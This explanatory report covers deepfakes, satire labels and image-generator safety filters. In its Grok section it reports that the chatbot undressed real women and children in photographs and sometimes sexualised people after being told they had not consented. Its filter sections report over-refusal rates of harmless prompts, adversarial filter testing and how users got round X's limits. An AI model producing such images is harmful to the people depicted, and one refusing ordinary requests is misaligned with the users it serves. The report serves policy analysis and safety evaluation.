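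In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, 53% of those who saw the deepfake after the warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 12% of the control group. A second experiment, with 275 Americans, added a general warning that deepfakes exist. A third, with 223 people in Britain, used a different video confession, in which a vegan influencer admitted eating meat. The table shows the share of participants in the two later experiments who judged the person guilty because of the video.

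| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Vegan influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Vegan influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the deepfake. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at the participants who agreed that the video was fake. Of the 52 who did so in the first experiment, 54% still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. This is better evidence that a known fake can influence people than an average believability score would be.

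The study has one serious weakness, which Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. Carter doesn't exist, so participants had no fact about his guilt to get right. If a storyteller introduces a character and then shows him confessing, it isn't foolish to assume that he is guilty in the story, even if the storyteller calls the video a deepfake. People might be more careful with a real official about whom they could find other evidence.

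Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with two experiments of 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician of being the driver, with or without a warning. The warning reduced suspicion of the politician, but people who read it were still more suspicious than a control group that saw no video. Even the warning and a voiceover saying the witness had old fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect, compared with unwarned viewers who heard that she was a respected doctor.

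Some of that remaining suspicion was reasonable, because the warning called the content only "likely to be false". But the researchers also showed the warning alone for at least five seconds, an advantage that real labels rarely have. A small mark in the corner of E, the cloned-voice parody, would probably have less effect.

The fake video in this experiment damaged the politician through an invented witness, without using his face or voice. A rule about likeness wouldn't have protected him, but rules on fraud or defamation might have.

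Warnings can also undermine real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely warned people that the real bribe recording was a deepfake, 66% relied on the recording, compared with 90% of those who saw no warning. The effect was small for the real vegan video. The general warning lowered judgements of guilt for both the real and the fake bribe videos without making people more likely to say they were watching a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings, which seem to raise doubt about videos in general rather than about fakes in particular.

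### Labels that say "satire"

Satirists usually want their audience to know that the events they describe didn't happen, but the audience often misses this. Mbakwe's *Fact-checking website cracks down on Christian satire site Babylon Bee* reports that in 2019 researchers at Ohio State University asked 800 Americans about false stories circulating widely on social media, and found that many people believed stories from satirical sites.

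Garrett, Bond and Poulsen found that labelling an article as satire was "uniquely effective", and that people were less likely to believe or share the labelled stories. *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019) compared three kinds of flag on inaccurate political posts in an experiment with 218 people. A flag saying that the publisher described itself as a source of humour worked better than flags from fact-checkers or other users, perhaps because it explains why the story is false without accusing anyone of lying.

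This suggests that "satire" or "parody" is a better label for E than "AI-generated". Listeners learn from the AI label how the campaign made the clip but not how to take it, and could still believe that a candidate really holds the views a synthetic voice reads out. But a label that reduces belief so well would also attract hoaxers who want to escape punishment, for instance by hiding the word "satire" at the foot of a fake news report.

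These experiments don't settle the judges' complaint that a disclaimer kills the joke. Garrett and colleagues report that people valued the satire label, which is weak evidence against the complaint, since someone can value a warning and still laugh less. People also shared labelled stories less and trusted their source less, both of which hurt satirists. The experiments used written stories and posts, and a photorealistic video may be harder to discount.

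### Consent and motive

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) surveyed a representative sample of US adults and found that they considered sexual deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful, and no less wrong when labelled as fictional. Labelling non-sexual deepfakes did make them seem much less wrong, and so did removing inherently defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up, people judged making and spreading a sexual deepfake to be as harmful as spreading real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

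Most people therefore seem to judge political fakes roughly by how realistic they are, and sexual fakes by whether the person depicted consented. The Oversight Board treats them similarly. These responses also support the DEFIANCE bill's approach of disregarding labels on sexual forgeries.

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, also varied the maker's motive. They asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The maker was either an intimate partner or a stranger. The video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something, and its purpose was to harm them, to entertain or to give the maker sexual pleasure. Each respondent judged three of the 18 possible scenarios, rating how acceptable it was to make the video, share it privately, share it publicly, reshare it and seek it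 out.

In the median scenario, about 90% of respondents called making the video unacceptable, and about 94% said the same of each kind of sharing. Only 53% objected to someone seeking the video out. South Korean law can punish people for knowingly watching a sexual deepfake, which is stricter than many of these respondents would be.

Motive strongly affected people's views about making a video. The odds of a more favourable answer were about 19 times as high when the purpose was entertainment as when it was harm, and about 7 times as high when it was sexual pleasure. When the maker shared the video, respondents judged sexual pleasure no more favourably than harm. They still judged entertainment more favourably, but by a smaller margin. They were more lenient towards a partner than a stranger, unless the partner meant harm.

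The scenarios didn't include a bikini edit like C, but they did include a stranger making a sports video for sexual pleasure. Nothing in the video was sexual, yet respondents found it almost as objectionable as one made to cause harm, and one wrote, "That's really creepy!" By that standard, the promise in C that the picture is "just for me" could make the edit worse.

The survey shows that people care about intent, but because the researchers told respondents the maker's motive as a fact, it doesn't show whether a model could apply an intent test.

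Objections to sexual deepfakes didn't come from a general dislike of sexual pictures. Of the 154 respondents who judged a sexual scenario involving a partner, 116 found it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images with consent, but none found it totally acceptable for a partner to make a fake one without consent.

Support for a consent test extends beyond sexual content. In a survey run by Ipsos, 84% of Americans agreed that people should have protection against unauthorised use of their voice and likeness, according to Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025). But it is easy to agree with protection in the abstract, and support would probably fall if the question mentioned that a president could use it to block a cartoon. Brigham and colleagues note earlier research in which people worried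 less about non-sexual deepfakes made for humour.

All these surveys measure what people say. Someone who condemns sexual deepfakes to a researcher may still open one when a friend sends it, and a respondent who tolerates a hypothetical video may feel differently about a real one.

### The people shown

Victims of image-based sexual abuse often suffer post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression, and many become isolated or lose trust in others, according to research that Brigham and colleagues summarise. That research covers real photographs and threats as well as deepfakes, so it can't show how much of the harm depends on other people believing the picture, or on how many of them see it.

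Umbach and colleagues asked about sexual deepfakes in ten countries. Few people had heard of them, but respondents generally thought that victims had a right to be upset, as Brigham and colleagues report. Men were more likely than women to say that they had made such material and that they had been victims of it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Deeptrace's 2019 count, in which women were the targets of almost all deepfake pornography, because Deeptrace counted videos, while Umbach and colleagues counted people who knew of a fake and were willing to report it. An actress who appears in thousands of videos may count as one victim in a survey, and a woman who never learns of a private fake won't be counted.

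Viewers' reactions can also harm the person shown. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* describes an experiment in which 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed with pictures of a fictitious politician. Explicit deepfakes lowered the politician's ratings for trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made people less willing to vote for them. The damage was greater for male politicians than for female ones, which the researchers hadn't expected.

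The public may underestimate this. In an earlier study cited by Brigham and colleagues, Fido and colleagues found that people considered sexual deepfakes less harmful when they showed celebrities, especially men. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Fido and colleagues asked people to judge how harmful the deepfakes were, while the experiment measured a loss of support that participants may not have noticed in themselves. But they are a reason not to let popular opinion decide how much protection famous men get.

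Surveys of victims can't settle whether a fake that nobody else sees harms anyone, since people can't report a picture they don't know about. Brigham and colleagues came closest by telling respondents to assume they didn't know about the video. Even in the most tolerated sexual scenario, where a partner made the video for their own pleasure, 82% found it unacceptable. One respondent explained that "my body and how it looks belongs to me", which is close to Benn's view. Another thought a video for a partner's pleasure was fine as long as nobody shared it. A third disliked the idea of a stranger making one, but said nobody could stop a person from fantasising or drawing a picture.

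Those answers show that most people object to secret deepfakes on principle. They aren't evidence of harm, because the respondents had to think about the video to answer, while the victim in Öhman's puzzle never thinks about it.

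## What a model can tell when the request arrives

The people surveyed about deepfakes could weigh motive and consent because the researchers stated both as facts. A model has only the information available when the request arrives. It can usually tell whether the picture involves someone very famous and whether it will contain nudity, but it can seldom tell why the user wants the picture and almost never whether the person shown agreed to it.

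### OpenAI's chain of filters

In commercial products, separate filters usually surround the image generator. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI describes a chain that works like this:

1. A text classifier checks the request and refuses it if it seems to break policy.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text and any uploaded pictures before they reach the generator.
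3. The generator makes the picture.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, which followed in September, OpenAI added a check that analyzes uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch "potential malicious edits". A filter has to consider both to find the problem in C, because the classmate's holiday photo is harmless alone and "put her in a bikini" would be harmless if the upload showed a cartoon character.

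To test the chain in Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. An automated grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI counted how many of the rule-breaking images each layer would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image.

| Mode | Images that broke policy | Caught by prompt layer | Caught by image layer | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
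|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 685 of 3,112 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Thinking | 464 of 6,944 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The image layer did better in both modes, as expected, since it had the picture. But the prompt layer caught 60 bad images in standard mode that the image layer missed. If the two layers' mistakes were unrelated, about 2.9% of the bad images would have got past both, close to the actual 3.9%. The layers therefore mostly fail on different images, which is a good reason to have both.

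About 0.9% of all images in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode broke the rules and got through, so the lower figures for thinking mode don't mean that users see more bad images. In thinking mode, the system turned most of the prompts into acceptable images, so fewer bad ones reached the filters. The prompt layer may do worse in that mode because the system adds details that the user never typed.

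OpenAI broke down its results for Images 2.5 by subject. The table shows the outcomes of the adversarial prompts for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two models in the release.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Unsafe picture shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

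The threefold improvement in the political result may come from a difference of only two pictures. The percentages fit a set of about 283 prompts in which the older model showed three unsafe pictures and the newer one showed one. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant.

It's also impossible to work out a figure for real people from these results. OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other", together with religious satire, attempts to get round the filters and several unrelated problems. The political category presumably includes many pictures of politicians, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. The test also uses only adversarial prompts, so it doesn't count wrongful refusals, and a system that refused all requests about politicians would get a perfect score for avoiding unsafe pictures of them.

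### Identity

A name in the prompt is the easiest sign of who a picture will show. In 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described lists of blocked words and a step in which ChatGPT rewrote prompts, partly to remove the names of public figures. Filtering names is easy, but many people share a name, and a description can identify someone without naming them.

Identifying a real person in an uploaded picture requires face recognition. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of election candidates on Instagram, used the standard method, in which one program finds each face in a picture and another compares it with photographs of known people, attaching a name if they match. The study also tried asking GPT-4o whether a particular candidate was in the picture. This doesn't need reference photographs, but it depends largely on what the model has already learned about that person.

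Models may have learned few faces. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-14B correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four photographs of each. It named the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four and the businessman Jack Ma in none. Larger models probably know more celebrities, but they can't have learned the name of a classmate who has never appeared in public.

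Companies also have good reasons not to let their models identify strangers, since a model that could name any woman from a photo taken on a train would be very useful to a stalker. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of privacy risks, found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused most requests to identify people, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often. A filter that can't identify the classmate can't look up whether she objects to edits. Recognising everyone would require a face database of the whole population. A voluntary register like YouTube's likeness detection would cover only those who knew about it and enrolled.

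A model can therefore protect famous people more easily because it can recognize them, although private people may need the protection more. A developer can partly fix this with rules that don't depend on knowing who someone is. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card, the video generator launched with one such rule, a restriction on uploads showing photorealistic people. The rule would have stopped a user from animating C's classmate even if the model didn't know who she was. It would also have stopped people from animating their own selfies, or photorealistic images of people who don't exist.

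A narrower rule could refuse only some edits, such as undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph. It would block far fewer legitimate requests, because few people have a good reason to want such an edit. The same approach helps with age, since the word "classmate" is enough reason to consider that the person pictured may be a child.

### Realism and Google's celebrity filter

Google's celebrity filter checks for both identity and realism. According to Google Cloud's documentation for image generation, the filter detects "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity". It returns different error codes for prompts and finished images. For Veo, Google's video generator, Google Cloud refers to a "prominent person" instead and mentions an allowlist of approved projects.

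The definition excludes A, the ink caricature of a head of government, and covers B, the photorealistic arrest, even if the user calls it satire. It doesn't cover C because the classmate isn't a celebrity, so she has to rely on the filters for sexual content and children.

When the filter checks a prompt, it has to predict how the picture will look. Terms like "ink drawing" and "press photo" make this easy, but many prompts don't mention a style. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on Google's developer forum, mkcoder described asking an older Google model for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face", with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The model returned the code for a celebrity in the prompt. The user hadn't asked for a photograph or said which John Smith to show. A reply suggested the system might associate the name with someone well known.

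One complaint can't show how often this happens, but anyone with a common name may share it with somebody famous. A filter that ignores names and restricts all pictures of people also blocks requests that name no one. Another user in the same thread said that "dog walking in a sunny park" had worked, but adding a man in a jogging suit had failed because Google required approval for pictures of people.

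Realism is much easier to judge from the finished picture. Simple software can tell most pencil sketches from photographs. Predicting whether viewers would believe a picture is harder. A filter for photographic style would misjudge both the senator on the dragon and the fake courtroom sketch. Google's documentation gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how well its filter handles even the easier task.

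### Sexual content

Filters seem to recognise sexual content in pictures better than any other kind. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* with 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, from 11 categories such as violence, politics and sexual content. They paired every image with the same nine editing instructions. Three were for neutral edits, such as improving the quality, three were for edits that would reduce harm by hiding something sensitive, and three were for harmful edits.

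In the sexual category, Google's Gemini editor allowed 65.2% of edits to safe images but only 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, the largest gap for any category. OpenAI's editor allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe sexual images. Yang and colleagues suggest that the systems benefit from years of work on detecting nudity.

In most other categories, the editors relied mainly on the wording of the instruction. Gemini refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's editor refused 81.6%, but they refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of the neutral instructions on unsafe images. When the instruction was harmful, the safety of the picture made almost no difference. Some of the leniency toward neutral instructions may be reasonable, because brightening an unpleasant photograph doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, and Yang and colleagues accept that refusing such edits is debatable. The tested versions were also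 older than Images 2.5, which checks the picture and prompt together.

OpenAI's editor allowed 70.4% of the edits to political images labelled unsafe, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. People agree fairly well on what nudity looks like but less on what makes a political picture unsafe, so each company's filter reflects its own choices.

Both editors also refused about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive parts of an unsafe image. A woman who wants to blur her face in an abusive picture before sending it to a lawyer could get the same refusal as the person who made it.

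In C, neither the original photo nor the result shows nudity, so a detector that looks only for exposed body parts might pass both. The best evidence is the change between them, since the user wants to show a real person in less clothing.

### Satire

Models are much worse at recognising satire. In *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected 9,576 posts from X and Reddit with mostly AI-generated images, divided equally into humour or satire, art, and misinformation. Their best classifier, which used both the image and the text of each post, put 71.6% of the posts in the right group. The same type of classifier scored 62.9% with only the image and 65.4% with only the text.

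They also tried Llama-3.2-11B, a general-purpose model, without training it for the task, and it scored 50.1%. When they told it to choose misinformation if it couldn't decide between misinformation and satire, its score on this collection rose to 62.3%, apparently because it had been mistaking a lot of misinformation for satire. A company that adopted this instruction would be choosing to mislabel more satire as misinformation.

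The best classifier recognised about 70% of the satire from Reddit but only 13.6% of the satire from X, a serious failure that the averages don't show. All of the misinformation came from X and most of the satire came from Reddit, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two sites apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier recognised 73% of the art from X. Skoularikis and colleagues attribute the failure to the shortage of satirical posts from X in the training data.

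The labels for satire and misinformation on X came from Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. These labels therefore record how other people understood a post, which may differ from what its maker meant.

For B, a content filter that relied on the same evidence would do worse than these classifiers, because the post's text doesn't exist yet when the user makes the request. The prompt may help if the joke is in the scene, as with the handcuffs made of red tape, but a plain arrest contains no such clue.

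A model may also recognise a joke without understanding it. *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Basnet, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models and found that they were moderately successful at spotting sarcastic posts but explained the sarcasm poorly. A model needs to understand the joke if a rule depends on what the satire is about, as when the EU asks whether an altered image clearly mocks a politician's decisions. *SatireDecoder* (2025) also treats understanding satirical images as difficult, and proposes a method to help models do it.

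In F, the senator's monologue, all the evidence is in the text. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting viral misinformation, notes that satire and parody share many features with such misinformation, such as emotional language and obvious villains. It calls this a structural limitation of any method that examines wording without access to the writer's intent.

Models may also mistake other text for satire. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) reports tests on Romanian sentences mixed with another language. Without training for the task, GPT-4.1 mini labelled 64.5% of the non-satirical sentences as satire and missed 11.7% of the satirical ones. Training Gemma 4 31B reduced the share of non-satirical sentences it labelled as satire from 40.6% to 22.2%, though it then missed slightly more satire. Single sentences in mixed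 languages are unusually hard to classify, so these rates probably don't apply to an English monologue. But if a policy exempts satire, a model with this tendency will exempt a lot of hoaxes.

### Intent

A classifier can often identify the apparent purpose of a request, but it has much more trouble identifying the sender's own purpose. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that safety classifiers give better labels when researchers also train them to summarise the user's intent. The summary comes from the prompt, so it helps when the wording reveals the purpose.

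A model can't tell honest users from malicious ones when they write the same thing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, paired each question with a harmless motive and a malicious one. A classifier that received only the question would have to treat both users alike. The same applies to B if a satirist and a hoaxer both ask for a realistic photograph of the politician's arrest.

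Models make many mistakes even with more information. In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 14 vision-language models a news picture, a caption and a trustworthy article about the same event. The models had to decide whether someone had changed the picture or caption to mislead readers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, caught 92.9% of the heavily altered captions, but only 66.4% of the heavily altered pictures and 43.9% of the subtly altered ones. Some of the smaller models classified everything as honest.

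Newer models would probably do better on that test. But a model asked for a picture often has no reliable article to compare it with. The test also left out stories about identifiable individuals, so the results don't show how well models judge fakes of politicians.

OpenAI tells its models not to ask users about their intent. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's main description of how its models should behave, that Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves. They still want it to consider the reasons users give. A stated reason can make a harmless interpretation more likely, and if it is a lie, part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the user. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it does little to help a politician once a fake depiction of their arrest has spread.

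Stated reasons are more useful when they count against the user. In an example from Askell and colleagues, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says they want to kill their sister with it. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user then claims to be joking. Few people falsely claim a murderous motive, so the admission is better evidence than an assurance of good intentions.

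### Consent

Even a signed licence doesn't help if the filter checks only the photograph. In *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, a post on another Google forum, Xerost described building a service that would make short videos of a celebrity artist, and reported having a signed licence from the artist and their agency that covered AI-generated video. Google's filter rejected the artist's photo before generation started because it showed a prominent person. Someone without a licence could have submitted the same photo, so the filter had no basis for treating Xerost differently.

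A company can check consent through the account instead. The allowlist for Veo suggests one way, in which Google would check a customer's licence once and then exempt the whole project. That could work for studios and agencies, but it is far too slow for a user whose friend has just agreed by text message to appear in a birthday card.

Users who want to edit pictures of themselves are easier to help. A service could ask them to verify their face, much as YouTube does for likeness detection, and compare uploads with the verified face. The service could then relax its rules for selfies without relying on users' word that they are the person pictured, though it would have to store or process more biometric data.

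Photographers and people who post pictures of themselves can also try to signal in advance that they object to edits. *MIRAGE* (2026), for example, describes invisible changes to a photo that make commercial editors refuse to edit it.

For everyone else, a developer has to decide what to assume. It makes sense to assume that people would consent to having a party hat added to their picture but not to being undressed in it. Either assumption can be wrong, but adding a hat without consent does much less damage than undressing someone without consent.

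### Distribution

A request sometimes reveals where the output will go. Someone who wants a campaign leaflet has to ask for a slogan, a party logo and perhaps the date of the election. In E, the cloned-voice parody, a closing line that says who paid for the advert makes it fairly clear that the user plans to broadcast the clip. The developer of an app that posts directly to social media has similar information.

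Without such clues, a model can't predict who will see the content, and a promise such as "just for me" isn't conclusive. The studies of satire and intent don't measure how well models predict distribution, so there is little basis for estimating how accurate those predictions are.

### When most users are harmless

Even an accurate detector of bad intent would wrongly flag many users, because most people who ask for pictures of real people probably mean no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a service receives 1,000,000 such requests, 0.5% of them malicious, and that its detector catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

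- Of the 5,000 malicious requests, it flags 4,500.
- Of the 995,000 harmless requests, it flags 49,750.
- It therefore flags 54,250 requests, of which only 8.3% are malicious.

If the service refuses everything the detector flags, it turns away about eleven harmless users for each malicious one, and 500 malicious requests still get through. Catching every malicious request would raise the malicious share of flagged requests only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless requests, 47.5% of flagged requests would be malicious.

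A detector's flags are more reliable when bad requests are common. If half of all requests to undress someone in an uploaded photo are malicious, 94.7% of the requests the original detector flags will be malicious. A developer should therefore consider the type of request before trying to judge the individual user. The same intent detector could do more harm than good on political jokes but be useful for edits that undress people.

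Measured rates of wrongful refusal can be much higher than 5%. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image-generation systems on prompts that sounded risky but were harmless, such as a request for a picture of James Bond's driving record, and on harmful versions of such prompts. The table shows the refusal rates for prompts about individuals' private information.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
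|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 7.5% | 55.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 36.0% | 58.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 0% |

The two versions of DALL·E 3 gave very different results, probably because OpenAI used stricter filters in ChatGPT. FLUX1.1-Pro refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, so its filter did worse on this subject than refusing prompts at random would have.

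Across all categories, systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 is a perfect match. These models are now old, and the table overstates how often ordinary users met a refusal because Cheng and colleagues chose prompts that another model often refused. But developers still have good reason to publish both error rates. OpenAI's newer scores for unsafe pictures would be much more informative alongside a score for harmless requests.

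### One response for everyone who might send the message

Askell and colleagues suggest that when Claude doesn't know what a user intends, it should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. In their example, the users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should explain what not to combine. Claude should be more cautious if the request is for detailed instructions for making the gas.

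Whether Claude should help depends on how severe the harm could be and how much other users benefit, as well as on how many users mean harm. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm people, because the harm would be so severe. It can carry out other tasks even if most users mean harm, provided that they can't do much damage or the remaining users benefit a lot.

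This reasoning works well for image generators too. If 1,000 people asked for A, the ink caricature of a head of government as a baby, most of them might want to humiliate the politician. The service should still draw it, because the drawing deceives nobody and people need to be able to mock those in power.

For C, by contrast, refusing does less harm. A few of the 1,000 users may have their classmate's permission, and they lose a picture if the service refuses. If it agrees, many of the others will have a sexualised picture on their phone of a classmate who hasn't given permission.

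B is harder because most users may well be joking, yet a single hoax could reach millions. The service could refuse, but it could also offer a cartoon of the arrest, or a photorealistic version with "PARODY" across the middle, either of which would hinder a hoaxer far more than a satirist.

For F, Claude could write an openly absurd monologue but decline to produce a realistic press statement. Anthropic's instruction to avoid creative writing about named public figures is stricter than this reasoning seems to require. It may still be sensible if Anthropic believes Claude often misjudges which monologues readers will recognise as jokes.

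The method's weakness is that somebody has to guess who the 1,000 people are. A developer can study complaints and suspended accounts, but will learn little from them about users who did nothing wrong. The mix of users also changes in response to the rules. If one company becomes the only place to get realistic arrest photos, hoaxers will move there, and a policy based on its old users will be too permissive.

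The table ranks the criteria from easiest to hardest to detect. The order is partly a judgement, because the tests used different models and different kinds of requests. Identity has two rows because fame makes a large difference.

| Rank | Criterion | Best evidence at request time | How well it works | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sexual content | Prompt, uploaded picture and the change between them | Well for nudity | Misses suggestive edits without nudity |
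| 2 | Realism | Requested style, then the finished picture | Probably well for style, less well for whether people will believe it | Blocks absurd photographs, passes deceptive drawings |
| 3 | Identity, famous people | Name or face | Well for the most famous, then falls quickly | Confuses people who share a name |
| 4 | Satire | Absurd content in the prompt | Poorly, especially without a caption | Accepts hoaxes or blocks jokes |
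| 5 | Intent | What the user volunteers | Well for admissions, poorly for assurances | Misses anyone who hides their purpose |
| 6 | Distribution | Format, stated audience, type of app | Untested in these studies | Relies on a promise to keep the file private |
| 7 | Identity, private people | Enrolment in a face-matching system | Hardly at all without enrolment | Leaves out those who never enrolled |
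| 8 | Consent | A licence or verified face linked to the account | Only after a separate check | Blocks people with permission, trusts people without it |

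## How gaps between the rules were used: incidents of 2025 and 2026

Better filters would not have prevented most of the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026. In each of them, an existing rule prohibited something very similar to what people made, but the rule applied to a different product, type of file or kind of person.

### Grok and other people's photographs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which has its own account on X. Anyone can call on that account beneath somebody else's post, and it replies in public. After xAI gave Grok image editing in December 2025, users asked it to undress women and children in photographs, or to put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results in the same thread.

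*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that people who made and spread sexual deepfakes used to have to find a tool, collect pictures of the target, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply.

xAI also knew more than developers usually do about where its pictures would go, because every picture from Grok's account was posted publicly as soon as it was made. xAI owned X as well, so it could see the prompt, the original photograph, the finished picture, the audience and the complaints. It could have applied a distribution test to every request without guessing whether the picture would be shared.

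Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

Several groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared first, on 5 January. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated the total from a random sample. Fontana and colleagues studied a period after X had introduced limits.

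| Estimate | Period | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |
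| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person, granted | 2.9% to 3.1% |

The January estimates are reasonably consistent, given that CCDH counted men and children as well as women. But they measured how sexual the pictures were, not whether the people in them were real or had agreed. An unknown share of the pictures will have been users' own selfies or invented women.

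Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and had no data from before X's limits, so they can't say whether abuse rose or fell. The difference between 65% and 3% in the table is therefore not evidence that the limits reduced the problem.

CCDH's figure for children also needs care. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but it is an estimate, not a minimum. CCDH's definition also included swimwear, so some of the pictures may fall outside the legal definition of such material. One was a child's selfie taken before school, edited to put her in a bikini, according to Engadget's *Grok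 generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still up.

Only 6% of the images in the AI Forensics study showed public figures, so even a filter that protected public figures perfectly would have missed most of what Grok produced.

### X's successive limits

On 8 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, but whether a user pays has nothing to do with whether the person in the photograph agreed. The best argument for the restriction is that payment makes abusive users easier to trace.

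A week later X said that nobody, paying or not, could prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". X limited some restrictions by country. According to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026), X said Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. This rule protects people according to where the user is, even though the woman in the photograph and the people who see the result may live elsewhere.

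Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X's limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Reuters reported in February that Grok sometimes sexualised people even when reporters told it that the people had not consented. That is a more basic failure than a missing rule, because a model can almost never find out for itself whether someone has consented, and here the reporters had told it.

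To see what still got through on X, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok. Of these, 51,477 included a picture Grok had made, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexual edits of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. In 57 of those, users presented themselves as the person shown, so the estimate is a range.

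Most of the confirmed requests involved changing someone's clothes. About 60% were for something more revealing and 54% for a sexualised outfit, but only 5% were specifically for swimwear. One would expect this pattern if X had blocked swimwear but not other ways of sexualising someone, though the study has no earlier data to prove it. Like Wu and colleagues, Fontana and colleagues want safeguards based on the whole exchange, including the original picture and any earlier edits.

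Intent may also be easier to see in an account's history than in any single message. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. X could have acted against these accounts without working out what anyone meant by a particular request.

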